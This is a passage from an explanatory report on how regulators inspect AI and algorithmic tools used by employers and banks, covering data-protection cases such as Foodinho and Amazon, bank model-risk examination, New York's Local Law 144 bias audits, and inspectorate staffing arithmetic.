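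This works because Purolea's duties did not depend on its use of AI, whereas Tilbrook's partly do. The legal test of whether a manager was meaningfully involved matters only if software makes or shapes the decisions, so an inspector who never learns about the tool may not know which questions to ask.

Purolea stopped making drugs, but the letter covers so many violations that nobody can attribute the closure to the finding about AI. The closure therefore doesn't show that this finding led to a stronger response than Foodinho's.

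### Another delivery firm, warehouses and recruitment tools

The Italian authority also inspected Deliveroo's Italian company in 2019 and fined it €2.5 million in July 2021, a few weeks after first fining Foodinho. It found similar problems in how the software managed about 8,000 couriers, whose location Deliveroo recorded every 12 seconds. Foodinho's managers presumably heard that a direct competitor had been fined for similar conduct. Foodinho still did not change significantly, which suggests that fining one company may do little to deter others, though other delivery firms may have reacted differently.

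In France, CNIL inspected the company that runs Amazon's warehouses after press reports about its practices, and also received complaints from employees. In January 2024 it announced a €32 million fine. Handheld scanners recorded what warehouse workers did and when. One indicator flagged a worker who scanned an item less than 1.25 seconds after the previous one, another flagged breaks in scanning of ten minutes or more, and a third flagged breaks of one to ten minutes. CNIL considered both this level of monitoring and the company's practice of keeping all the data for 31 days excessive. Amazon rejected the conclusions as factually incorrect.

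The scanners made this case easier to inspect than Tilbrook's hiring tool. They timed the workers to the second, and the workers knew from daily experience that someone was using the results. The evidence and the people with reason to complain were both in the building. The dispute was also mostly about whether the employer could justify a practice, not whether it existed.

The British regulator, the ICO, took a more cooperative approach to recruitment software. Between August 2023 and May 2024 it audited companies that develop or provide AI recruitment tools, with their consent. For its later study, described earlier, it gathered material from employers instead. The auditors found that some tools let recruiters filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics, and that some inferred a candidate's sex or ethnicity from details such as their name. The ICO made almost 300 recommendations,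 which the companies accepted in full or in part.

An audit of a provider can't show what managers at an employer like Tilbrook do with the scores. Accepting a recommendation also doesn't prove that a company carried it out. And companies that volunteer for an audit may have less to hide than those that refuse.

### What made the inspections work, and what slowed them

The three inspections with the most detailed records compare as follows:

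| | Foodinho, 2019 | Foodinho, 2022–23 | Purolea, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Authority's own initiative | Press reports after a death, then a complaint | Not given in the letter |
| Days on site | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| Main evidence about software | Company's systems and documents | Live platform, database searches, app's servers | Owner's statements |
| Time from first visit to decision or letter | 23 months | 23 months | 5 months |
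| Sanction | €2.6 million | €5 million | Warning letter |
| Later conduct | No significant change, according to the authority | Some changes during the inquiry; shift data later deleted | Production stopped |

Inspections prompted by scandals may miss problems in hiring, because rejected applicants seldom know enough to prompt a visit. Foodinho's second inspection followed a death, a tactless message that the family made public and, probably, months of work by technical volunteers. The first Foodinho inspection shows that an authority can find serious violations without waiting for a scandal. But it is only one case, and the authority had presumably chosen food delivery because it already suspected problems in the industry.

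Most of the findings at Foodinho required someone who could read a database query, notice that a filter excluded the wrong records and compare two lists of reasons, but they did not require expertise in machine learning. An agency could train ordinary inspectors to do some of this, or send one data analyst with each team. The analysis of the app's traffic was more specialized, and EDRi warns that such work is expensive. A regulator may do better to use reports from outside researchers, as probably happened here, than to employ specialists in every office.

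Access made the biggest difference. The authority found contradictions by checking the company's written answers against the file of past deactivations, the query and the app's servers. Foodinho tried to limit that access by declining to say how many people across the Glovo group could see couriers' data in other countries. It argued that the platform belonged to its Spanish parent and that the question was outside the Italian authority's powers. The authority rejected the argument because Foodinho decided how to use the data of couriers in Italy, but it still didn't get the number.

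The delay is harder to excuse. In 23 months Tilbrook would run about four hiring rounds and process 40,000 applications. Fair procedure accounts for some of the time. The Italian authority notified Foodinho of the suspected violations in October 2023, received its defence and heard its representatives in December, and accepted further submissions until June 2024. The FDA took only five months over Purolea, but it issued a warning letter inviting a reply within 15 working days, not a final penalty. A regulator that warned a firm early and decided on the fine later could act quickly and still give the firm a fair hearing. The Italian authority can order changes as well as impose fines, but it left most of its orders to the end.

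### How many violations the inspectors missed

Published decisions describe what inspectors found, but the detection rate can't be calculated from them because nobody knows how many violations there were. The Foodinho case is direct evidence that inspectors can miss something important. The authority dates its findings on location sharing to the July 2023 visits, although the sharing had gone on for a long time by then. Its inspectors had already spent four days at the company in that inquiry and two in 2019. They may not have looked for the sharing, since the inquiry began with account deactivations, but it still affected couriers.

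Case records are also a biased sample of inspections. A visit that ends without a violation rarely leads to a long public decision, so the records include almost none of the visits where inspectors opened the software and missed a fault. Five or six published cases of violations are compatible with a detection rate of either 90% or 10%.

A regulator could estimate the detection rate by sending two teams to the same firms without letting them share findings. Biologists use the same method, called capture–recapture, to count fish in a lake. Suppose one team finds 12 violations and the other finds 10, and six appear on both lists. The first team found six of the second team's 10, which suggests that it detects 60% of violations. The estimated total is 12 / 0.6 = 20 violations. Together the teams found 16 different ones, so about four remain undiscovered.

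The calculation assumes that a violation found by one team is no more likely than any other to be found by the second. But both teams will notice the obvious faults and overlook the obscure ones, which inflates the overlap and makes the detection rate look too high. The Foodinho inquiry can't provide such an estimate, because the inspectors knew from a complaint what to look for in July. A regulator could also hide a few known faults in copies of old decision logs and count how many its inspectors find. This would measure at least the part of the detection rate that depends on reading records.

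## How bank examiners check the models that banks use

At Foodinho, the inspectors had to work out for themselves what the company's software did. A bank examiner usually gets more help, because the bank's own staff should already have listed its models, tested them and recorded any problems. The examiner checks whether they did this properly and whether anyone acted on the results. The practice is decades old. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin to banks, mentions guidance from 1997 on how to examine credit-scoring models.

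### One credit model, from the list to the loan files

Suppose Linden National, a US bank with $40 billion in assets, uses a statistical model to decide who gets a personal loan. The model estimates each applicant's chance of defaulting within a year, and the bank turns down anyone above 8%. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with the OCC and the FDIC, describes how a bank should look after such a model. At Linden it comes to four steps:

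1. The bank enters the model in its model inventory, a list of the models it uses with their purpose, owner, version and risk level. Linden's inventory has 240 entries.
2. It ranks the model by risk, which depends on the model's complexity and data, how much business relies on it and what it is for. The credit model decides on $2 billion of loans, so it ranks high. A model that forecasts calls to the help desk ranks low.
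3. People who did not build the model validate it, normally before the bank first uses it. They question its assumptions and test it on loans that the developers did not use, including more recent ones.
4. The bank monitors the results by comparing the defaults that the model predicted with those that happened.

An examiner checks a sample of this work rather than repeating it all. The examiner might pick 12 of the 240 models, mostly high-risk ones but also a few that Linden ranked as low-risk, to see whether that ranking is right. To check that the inventory is complete, the examiner can compare it with the bank's payments to software vendors, or ask loan officers which scores they look at.

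The examiner reads the credit model's validation report, its monitoring reports and the minutes of the committee that discussed them. Suppose the March monitoring report covers 10,000 borrowers to whom the model gave an average default risk of 4%. The model predicted 400 defaults, but 560 borrowers defaulted. If borrowers default independently of each other, chance would typically move the total by only about 20 (the square root of 10,000 × 0.04 × 0.96), so the model is underestimating the risk. Its design may not be at fault, because many borrowers default together in a recession, but its estimates are still too low.

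Linden's own policy requires a correction when defaults exceed the prediction by 25%, and here they exceed it by 40%. The simplest correction multiplies every estimate by 1.4. An applicant with a 6% estimated chance of default would move to 8.4%, over the limit, and the lending department would lose business. According to the minutes, the department asked in April to delay the correction, and nobody raised it again. The examiner has found that managers ignored a warning from the bank's staff, which is more serious than a missing document. Linden lacked what the guidance calls "effective challenge", which is criticism from people with enough expertise, independence and influence to get a model changed.

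The examiner can then apply ordinary transaction testing to the model by drawing a sample of past loans and checking that each score came from the validated version and that loan officers stayed within the limit.

If the lapse is serious enough, the OCC issues a "matter requiring attention", a formal notice of a deficient practice. But if each default costs Linden $6,000, the 160 unpredicted defaults cost $960,000, which is small for a bank of its size. Under the November 2026 rule on material financial risks, Linden might receive only an informal observation.

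### What replaced the 2011 guidance

The four steps come largely from guidance that the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued in April 2011, best known by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7. The FDIC adopted it in 2017. Banks and their service providers relied on it heavily, according to *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick. The three agencies replaced it on 17 April 2026. The OCC also withdrew its 1997 guidance on credit scoring and the model-risk booklet in its examiners' handbook.

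| | SR 11-7 (2011) | Revised guidance (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Banks it mainly concerns | All, in proportion to their use of models | Those with over $30 billion in assets |
| "Model risk" | Adverse consequences of wrong or misused results, including damage to reputation | Adverse financial consequences |
| How often to review a model | At least once a year | Depends on the model |
| Generative AI and agents | Not mentioned | Excluded |

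Supervisors won't criticize a bank merely for departing from the new guidance, but they can still act if poor control of a model breaks a law or makes the bank unsafe. The guidance also excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules, so Foodinho's courier score, a weighted average, might not have counted as a model.

The agencies excluded generative AI and agents because these are "novel and rapidly evolving", and left banks to choose suitable controls under their general risk management. They also planned to ask the industry for information about how banks use AI. *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (July 2026), an analysis by the consultancy CRA, still describes that request as planned.

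On 4 November the OCC gave its examiners a framework that mainly covers generative AI and agents. It uses the Trump administration's term for AI, "Super Intelligence". The framework bases the strength of controls on what could go wrong, not on how advanced the software is (OCC, 2026). A simple agent that can start payments may therefore need tighter control than a sophisticated model that only helps draft internal documents.

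Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that the framework also distinguishes two kinds of human control. A person "in the loop" approves an action before it happens, while a person "on the loop" monitors the system and has the practical ability to intervene. A manager at Tilbrook who rejects red-scored applications without reading them is only nominally in the loop.

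Suppose Linden lets an AI agent answer customers and refund fees of up to $50. An examiner could ask which accounts the agent can open, who reviews its refunds and how quickly someone could switch it off. Past test results would be less reassuring than for the credit model, because the agent may answer the same question differently on two days, and the vendor may have changed the underlying model in between. The framework suggests adapting the frequency of checks to such changes. It gives examiners a list of things to ask about, but Morrison Foerster points out that it sets no enforceable standards for banks.

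State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, and in September their umbrella group published its own questions, document requests and risk tiers for examining AI, according to Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026). Federal examiners had started asking about AI in routine examinations by June, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026).

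In October 2026 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, issued a single set of guidelines for all financial institutions and all forms of AI, including generative AI and agents, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. The guidelines take effect on 7 October 2027. *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* (Tan, 2026) reports that MAS still plans to consult firms in 2027 on what more to say about agents, so that question is also unsettled in Singapore.

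### What supervisors found when they looked

From 2019 to 2023 the OCC reviewed how seven large banks used AI. *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes the results. Many of the banks managed the risks of their AI models satisfactorily, and the OCC issued no matters requiring attention in the review. But some banks' risk assessments ignored features specific to AI, and some banks had rated their AI models as low risk. All seven gave only limited information about how they checked for bias.

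The low rankings matter because a bank's ranking determines how much checking a model gets. If Linden validated high-risk models every year and low-risk ones every four years, moving a model from high to low would remove three of every four validations. The banks gave reasons for their rankings, but the OCC recommended that they reconsider the method and consider compliance, operational and reputational risks. An examiner who sampled only from the top of each bank's list would have missed the problem.

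Between the 2020 fiscal year and the time of GAO's report, the OCC issued 17 AI-related matters requiring attention, or about three a year. The count may be low because banks manage AI well or because examiners seldom looked at it closely. According to GAO, financial firms were also using generative AI in relatively few ways during this period, mostly to help their own staff.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates investment firms, found weaker controls outside banking. In 2023 it examined how about 30 investment advisers governed their use of AI and what they told clients about it. Most had no comprehensive policies on AI, and several had misrepresented their use of it. The SEC has also charged firms with misleading the public about AI they claimed to use. Firms may therefore overstate their use of AI, although many employers in the ICO's study understated it. The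 SEC used the 2023 examinations partly to decide which advisers to examine more intensively. A labour inspectorate could use short first visits in the same way.

MAS reviewed banks in mid-2024 and published its findings in *Artificial Intelligence Model Risk Management* (2024). The paper covers inventories, risk rankings, validation and monitoring, among other topics. According to Rahmat Lim's *MAS publishes information paper on AI model risk management* (2024), a law firm's summary, it sets out good practices such as updating existing policies for AI and creating forums where different departments discuss its risks. These examples are evidence that banks can do these things, but they don't show how many banks fail to. MAS later based its guidelines on the review, so banks' existing practices helped shape what supervisors now expect of the whole industry.

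In 2024 the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority surveyed 118 financial firms, and three-quarters said they already used AI. Only 34% said they fully understood the AI they used, while 46% said they understood it partly, largely because other companies had built it. No inspector verified the answers, but firms have little reason to tell a regulator that they understand their AI less well than they do.

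### Why banks show examiners their problems

A bank needs a licence to operate. Supervisors can withdraw it in extreme cases, but more often they can hold up a merger or a new branch. Examiners also return regularly, and the largest banks have examiners assigned to them all year. If Linden promises to correct its credit model, it will have to show the same agency that it has done so. Examiners in regular contact with a company would probably catch a reversal like Foodinho's return to facial recognition.

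US law treats examination findings as confidential, so a bank can admit to examiners that its model is wrong without alarming depositors or giving evidence to people who might sue it. Regulators also have to protect the information they collect. In a joint statement on highly sensitive information, the OCC (2026) and other agencies discuss ways to copy and store less of it. They also promise to tell a bank within 72 hours of a serious breach involving confidential supervisory information.

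Because findings are confidential, they also can't deter other firms the way OSHA's press releases seem to have done. Confidentiality can even prevent the company that built the faulty software from learning of the finding. In October 2025 the Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group, asked the government to let banks share supervisory information with their vendors where necessary, so that vendors could help banks answer examiners fully (CBA 2025). This would also help vendors fix their products.

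The bank's own staff do most of the checking. If validating a model takes 150 hours on average, validating all 240 of Linden's models once takes 36,000 hours, or about 20 people working for a year. A team of examiners that spends 400 hours checking 12 models relies on 90 times as much work by people it doesn't employ. Those people have the same conflict of interest as Gujarat's pollution auditors, because the firm they check pays them.

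Banking reduces this conflict in several ways. Validators should not depend on the lending department for their careers, internal auditors check whether the bank follows its own procedures, and examiners recheck some of the work. But the 2026 guidance states that the quality of validation depends on how rigorous it is "rather than on organizational structure". This gives banks more freedom over where they place validators, so examiners have more reason to test the validators' independence by following a disputed finding, like the one about Linden's credit model, to see whose view prevailed.

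Supervision as a whole has restrained banks' risk-taking, as the thrift crisis showed, but the studies of its effects did not measure the effect of examining models separately.

### Good procedure and bad outcomes

Critics of model examinations argue that a bank can have a complete inventory and a thick validation report and still use a model that treats people badly. The agencies reply that validation includes outcomes analysis, which compares predictions with what happened. This worked at Linden, where the monitoring report showed 160 unpredicted defaults.

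However, that comparison covers only people who got loans. If the model wrongly refuses a nurse who would have repaid, Linden never finds out. The bank's data will show mistakes that cost it money but miss many wrongful refusals. Tilbrook has the same problem, because it can see how its new drivers perform but not how a rejected applicant would have done.

A bank could learn more by approving a few randomly chosen applicants from those just over the limit. Suppose Linden lends to 200 people with an estimated default risk of 9%. The model predicts 18 defaults. If only 8 default, the model probably overestimates this group's risk. At $6,000 per default, the test has cost $48,000, before counting the interest the others paid. The guidance doesn't require such a test, and a bank has little financial reason to run one unless it expects to find good customers.

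A model can also be biased, predicting defaults accurately on average while overestimating the risk for one group. Supervisors can answer that other examinations cover compliance with fair-lending law, which applies whether or not a lender uses AI. That answer would be stronger if the seven banks in the OCC's review had been able to say more about their own checks. US law also requires lenders to give refused applicants specific reasons, so an applicant may notice that a reason is false and complain. That duty remains, although in May 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which enforces consumer law at large banks, withdrew two circulars explaining how the duty applies to complex algorithms.

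Regulators have acted on both bad outcomes and bad procedures. In 2022, the consumer bureau took action against a large bank whose automated fraud detection had unlawfully frozen customers' accounts. The National Credit Union Administration (NCUA), which supervises member-owned lenders, wrote formally to a credit union about an AI program that approved loans instantly without safeguards such as checking applicants' income. If the NCUA had waited for evidence of harm, it would have had to wait for the loans to go bad.

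Bankers complain that examiners criticize paperwork that has no bearing on a bank's safety. The agencies have largely accepted this complaint in the revised guidance and in the rule on material financial risks. Those changes do little for a borrower who is refused a loan, because the borrower's loss is not a financial risk to the bank. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that in October 2026 the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee urged regulators to scrap policies that make it harder for examiners to criticize banks, warning that the policies could obstruct oversight of risks from AI.

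### Models that vendors keep closed

Many banks buy their models, and a vendor may refuse to hand over the code, the training data or the method. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies acknowledge this in the revised guidance but still expect a bank to understand the model and validate it or have someone else do so. A bank can do much of this without those details. Linden could send the vendor 5,000 old applications from people who got loans, without saying who repaid, and compare the model's scores with the repayment records. If borrowers with poor scores defaulted no more often than the rest, the bank would know that the model was useless.

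Such a test can't explain why a model fails, and it applies only to the version that Linden tested. The guidance also asks banks to document, justify and evaluate any adjustments they make to a vendor's model. Singapore's guidelines similarly hold financial firms accountable for AI that third parties develop or operate for them, according to CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026). That accountability gives a bank a reason to demand information from a vendor before signing a contract, though a small bank may have little bargaining power.

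US bank regulators can also examine the services a vendor provides to a bank. The NCUA, which regulates credit unions, lost its power over vendors at the end of 2001, and Congress hasn't restored it, though GAO asked it to consider doing so in 2003, 2015 and 2025. Credit unions seldom have the resources to build their own AI, so they usually rely on vendors. NCUA examiners can see how a credit union manages its vendor but have no right to examine the vendor's service. The NCUA's chairman warned GAO that restoring the power might reduce the quality and quantity of vendors' services to credit unions. A mass withdrawal seems unlikely, because banks' vendors have worked under such a power for years, but credit unions are smaller customers and some vendors might decide that serving them isn't worth the trouble.

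Examiners' skills also limit these checks. The CBA asked federal agencies to close gaps in their staff's knowledge of AI, and three private organizations told GAO that inexperienced supervisors might burden firms with unwarranted examinations. The agencies have responded with training, and the Federal Reserve and the OCC have written internal guides to help examiners assess banks' AI. An examiner who doesn't understand a vendor's model may also accept a poor validation of it, and the industry has less reason to complain about that mistake.

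### What an employer or a shop would be missing

Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, argues that examiners already have some of the tools they need to make sure banks' AI operates safely. Those tools work best on a firm that is organized like a bank:

| | Linden National | Tilbrook Freight |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | Its supervisor can restrict or close it | It may need a licence to run lorries, but not to use hiring software |
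| Next visit | Within 12 months | Perhaps never |
| Findings | Confidential, so admitting a fault is less risky | Often public if they lead to a fine |
| Internal checkers | Validators and auditors | A personnel department that chose the tool |
| Evidence of mistakes | Defaults, counted every month | Few records, and none on how rejected applicants would have done |
| Vendor | Examiners may inspect its services to the bank | Access depends on the country and the law |

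Tilbrook could copy the inventory cheaply, since a list of its AI tools with their versions and settings might fit on a page. Validation would cost €7,500 (150 hours at €50 an hour), more than a third of the €20,000 a year that Tilbrook saves by skipping its reviews. Linden can spread a similar cost over $2 billion of loans. Tilbrook would also have to pay an outsider, because nobody on its staff is both qualified to test the tool and independent of the people who use it.

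An inspector may learn little even from a small shop's model inventory. Suppose the owner pays a monthly fee for a camera system that flags suspected shoplifters. The owner can't test its accuracy and has no validation report for an inspector to read. A regulator could require the vendor to pay for one independent validation covering all its customers, which might cost less than €40 per shop if spread across 200 shops. But that report would not show whether this shop's staff look at the pictures before they confront someone, and no one in the shop has the job of checking.

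## Counts: how many firms comply and how many inspectors there are

Most employers are more like that shop than like Linden National, and their regulators often don't know which of them use AI. In July 2023 New York City became the first place in the world to require bias audits of hiring tools. It has enforced the requirement mainly by waiting for complaints and reading what employers publish, so its experience is good evidence of what a regulator can achieve without visits.

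### What Local Law 144 requires

The city's Local Law 144 covers software that scores, ranks or classifies candidates for a job or a promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates about the tool at least 10 business days before using it. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law and, on its page *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, invites the public to report employers that break it.

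In a bias audit, the auditor works out what share of each sex and racial group the tool passes, then divides it by the share for the most successful group to get an "impact ratio". At Tilbrook, where the tool marked 12% of women and 20% of men green, the ratio for women would be 12 / 20 = 0.6. US agencies generally treat a ratio under 0.8 as evidence of a discriminatory effect, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.6 and still comply.

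It is harder to establish whether the law applies at all. Under DCWP's rules, it covers a tool only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. So two employers can use the same software while only one needs an audit. If Tilbrook were in New York, its written policy describing the tool as an aid would suggest that the law didn't apply, but its manager's habit of rejecting red-scored applications unread would suggest that it did. In practice the employer makes this judgement itself, and an outsider can't check it.

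### 18 audits from 391 employers

*Null Compliance* (2024), a study by researchers at Cornell University and partner organizations, counted what employers had published in the law's first months. The researchers took a random sample of 391 employers, mainly from companies that had recently hired Cornell graduates. In October and November 2023, 155 students searched the employers' websites and their pages on two job sites, for up to 30 minutes per employer. The researchers then checked the students' findings.

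| | Employers | Published a bias audit | Published a notice to candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Not advertising there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Fewer than 5% of the employers had published an audit, but the rest didn't necessarily break the law. An employer might not use a covered tool, might have decided that its tool falls outside the law, or might still be looking for an auditor. It might have emailed the notice to candidates, which the law allows, or put the audit where a student couldn't find it in half an hour. It might never have heard of the law, or it might have paid for an audit and decided to keep the results private. Only some of these employers are breaking the law, and an outsider can't tell which ones. The researchers call this problem "null compliance".

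Consumer Reports emailed employers to find out what the students had missed. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law didn't apply to them and two others supplied audits. One company said it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York. The law had evidently changed that company's behaviour, but a count of published audits wouldn't show that.

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) reports a much longer search that found more audits. After hundreds of hours, the researchers had found 44 reports covering 116 audits by early November 2024. They still found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, even though over 98% of those companies use software to track applicants, according to an industry report. Some of that software may fall outside the law, and not every company hires in New York. DCWP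 had no public register of audits, so the researchers had to search careers pages, privacy policies and auditors' websites. Employers and auditors often posted a new audit at the same web address as the old one, so an official who looked later could not tell whether the employer had complied the year before.

Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios in the Cornell study were below 0.8, perhaps because employers mostly publish favorable results. In interviews for a companion study, people who work in the audit industry said that many of the tools on the market, if not most, fall below that level. Several audit firms said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. DCWP can fine an employer for not publishing, but publishing a ratio of 0.6 may be riskier because it could help rejected applicants or a federal agency bring a much more expensive discrimination case.

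Missing data can also make a tool look fairer than it is. Suppose a tool passes 500 of 1,000 men and 420 of 1,000 women, which gives a ratio of 0.84. The audit leaves out another 300 applicants who didn't state their sex, 60 of whom passed. If they were all women, the tool passed 480 of 1,300 women, or 37%, and the ratio is 0.74. Gerchick and colleagues found that missing data like this could often bring the audited tools below the four-fifths threshold.

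### One problem or seventeen

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how DCWP had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. DCWP had checked the bias audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* explains that the staff questioned the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the people who did them, the data and methods, and how employers had posted the results.

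Both groups of officials worked mainly from published documents, so the difference between one and 17 suggests that DCWP did its desk review badly, and is not evidence against desk review itself. The agency had a formal workbook for such cases and could get technical help from the city's Office of Technology and Innovation, but it used neither when deciding whether the companies had broken the law. If all 17 violations were real and DCWP's one was among them, its detection rate was about 6%. In the earlier example, where inspectors check 5% of firms each year and a firm gains €20,000 by violating, that rate would require a fine of €6.8 million.

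Even a perfect review of these 32 companies would have missed what is probably the most serious violation, using a hiring tool without any audit. DCWP took the companies from lists of employers with published audits, which Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union, a civil-rights group, had compiled. An employer that had never commissioned an audit could not have been on those lists.

DCWP relied on complaints to find such employers, but it received only two in two years, according to a technology vendor's blog post, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*. The Comptroller's staff made 12 test calls to the city's complaint line, and only three reached DCWP. One caller was advised to complain to the employer. Lost calls explain only part of the low count. If three out of four complaints never reached DCWP, the two that did would represent about eight attempts, which is still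 very few for a city of more than eight million people. People who don't know that software scored them also have no reason to complain about a missing audit.

DCWP replied that it had seen no evidence of widespread violations. That is weak evidence of compliance, since it had mostly looked at employers that had already published an audit. It also said it lacked the resources to do much more than respond to complaints. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised to use interviews, demonstrations of tools and reviews of system documents. But it declined to study why so few people complain, to set up ways of finding violations without a complaint, or to fully investigate all the possible violations the Comptroller's staff had listed.

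### What a visit would have added

A visit would have added little to most of the 17 findings, because an official at a desk can see whether an audit covers every required group and can ask the auditor for a contract or a data file.

Visits would have helped far more with employers that had published nothing, which made up 253 of the 267 employers with New York jobs in the Cornell sample. At one of these, an inspector could follow a rejected application through the system, as at Tilbrook, to find out whether software had scored it and whether the score counted enough in the decision for the law to cover the tool.

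DCWP could have tested its claim without visiting all 253. If inspectors had picked 59 at random and found no covered tool without an audit, the city could have been 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the group were breaking the law in this way, provided the inspectors would have recognized a violation.

The agency's legal power to do this is less clear. According to *Null Compliance*, Local Law 144 gives DCWP no powers to investigate proactively, but Timko and Schmidt report that the Comptroller's staff concluded the law does allow proactive enforcement. DCWP's commissioner can also issue subpoenas, according to *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a briefing by the law firm WilmerHale, so the agency could probably get some records without entering a building.

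A visit would not by itself have made any tool fairer. An inspector who found an impact ratio of 0.6 could cite the employer under Local Law 144 for failing to publish it, but not for the ratio itself. The demonstrations DCWP now plans would also show only what an employer does while an official watches.

Connecticut's later law is based partly on New York's but omits the bias audit. From October 2027, employers there must tell candidates a tool's trade name, its purpose and the kinds of data it analyses, according to Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). An inspector could use the trade name to connect a fault at one employer with other employers that bought the same product. But the duty applies only if the tool's output is a "substantial factor" in the decision, so an employer can again decide that it has nothing to disclose.

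### The fines and a new commissioner

Fines under Local Law 144 run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, so one violation that lasted all year could cost up to $547,500 (365 × $1,500). The law doesn't specify whether officials should count violations by tool, applicant or job advertisement, so the total could be much higher. But if DCWP penalized only one violator in 1,000 each year, the expected loss from a $547,500 fine would be less than $550 a year, which is almost certainly less than an independent audit would cost.

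DCWP became more aggressive in 2026 under a new commissioner, Samuel Levine, who had run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. It gained money, staff and a Research and Analytics Division. WilmerHale advises companies to list their automated hiring tools now. In May, Levine told the city council that the agency employed 409 people and was authorized to employ 561 (*Testimony of Commissioner Samuel A.A. Levine*, 2026). It will receive 181 posts in stages by the 2029 fiscal year. In the autumn, Levine outlined an AI strategy that emphasizes enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*.

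Oversight of hiring tools may not benefit much. In the May testimony, Levine described cases about couriers' pay, work schedules and hidden fees, but did not mention Local Law 144. He said that the first new posts would go towards implementing major new laws. A bill introduced the same month would create an office of AI oversight inside DCWP, according to intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 919* (2026). The office would handle complaints about AI that breaks consumer-protection laws. The bill was still in committee in June. An office that depends on complaints could easily repeat the experience with Local Law 144.

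### How often an inspector could come

Even long-established inspectorates reach few workplaces. OSHA carries out roughly 34,000 federal inspections a year and covers about 7 million worksites, so it would need about 200 years to visit each one once. The AFL-CIO, the largest US federation of trade unions, put the figure at 185 years in its 2025 report on workplace deaths. It counted about 1,800 federal and state safety inspectors, or one for roughly every 85,000 workers.

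The International Labour Organization has used a benchmark of one labour inspector per 10,000 workers for rich countries. The United States would need about 15,000 safety inspectors to reach that ratio. If the number of visits rose in proportion, inspectors would visit each workplace about once every 24 years. The benchmark is a rough guide, since the organization's Convention 81 simply requires enough inspectors to do the job.

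Enforcement of the EU's AI Act may start with far fewer staff. The European Commission estimated when it proposed the act in 2021 that each member state would need 1 to 25 full-time staff to supervise it, or 27 to 675 across the EU. The Commission's own AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, but it does not supervise ordinary employers. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, found that 20% of firms with at least 10 employees used AI in 2025, or about 300,000 firms.

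If a visit takes two officials one week, including writing the report, each official adds about 20 visits a year. Not every firm that uses AI has a high-risk use, such as hiring, so the table also shows the figures if only one in ten does.

| | 27 staff | 675 staff |
|---|---|---|
| Visits a year | 540 | 13,500 |
| Time to visit 300,000 firms that use AI | 556 years | 22 years |
| Time to visit 30,000 firms with a high-risk use | 56 years | 2.2 years |

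The bottom right-hand figure would be a respectable inspection rate, not far from that of US banks. But regulators would reach it only if they knew which 30,000 firms to visit and all 675 people made visits instead of writing guidance, answering letters or defending decisions in court.

Twenty visits per person may also be too many. According to Levine's March testimony (2026), DCWP completed over 52,000 inspections and 1,230 investigations in a year with 387 staff on its own work, or about 134 inspections and three investigations per employee. Establishing how a firm uses a hiring tool is closer to an investigation than to a quick check that a shop displays its licence. The second inquiry into Foodinho took six days on site and almost two years in total.

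The fine needed to deter a firm varies just as widely. With 13,500 visits among 300,000 firms, the inspection rate is 4.5%, close to the 5% in the Tilbrook example, and a fine of about €890,000 would be enough if inspectors find half of the violations. With 540 visits, the rate is 0.18% and the fine would have to exceed €22 million, which is more than Tilbrook could legally be fined. The AI Act caps fines for breaking most of its duties at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for smaller firms.

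Data-protection authorities already have inspectors, but those inspectors also handle every other kind of privacy problem. CNIL made 165 on-site checks in 2025, across all subjects. If 10,000 French employers used tools like Tilbrook's, CNIL would need about 61 years to visit them all at that rate, even if it visited nobody else. Better targeting would help, as it could have at OSHA, but only once a regulator knows roughly which employers use which tools.

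### Finding people who can read the log

Extra inspectors will achieve little if they don't know what to ask for. In June 2025 Vilda Vera Mayuga, then DCWP's commissioner, told the city council that DCWP lacked specialist knowledge of both AI and discrimination. She said the previous city administration had passed Local Law 144 in its last month and provided no new resources to fill the gap (Mayuga 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*).

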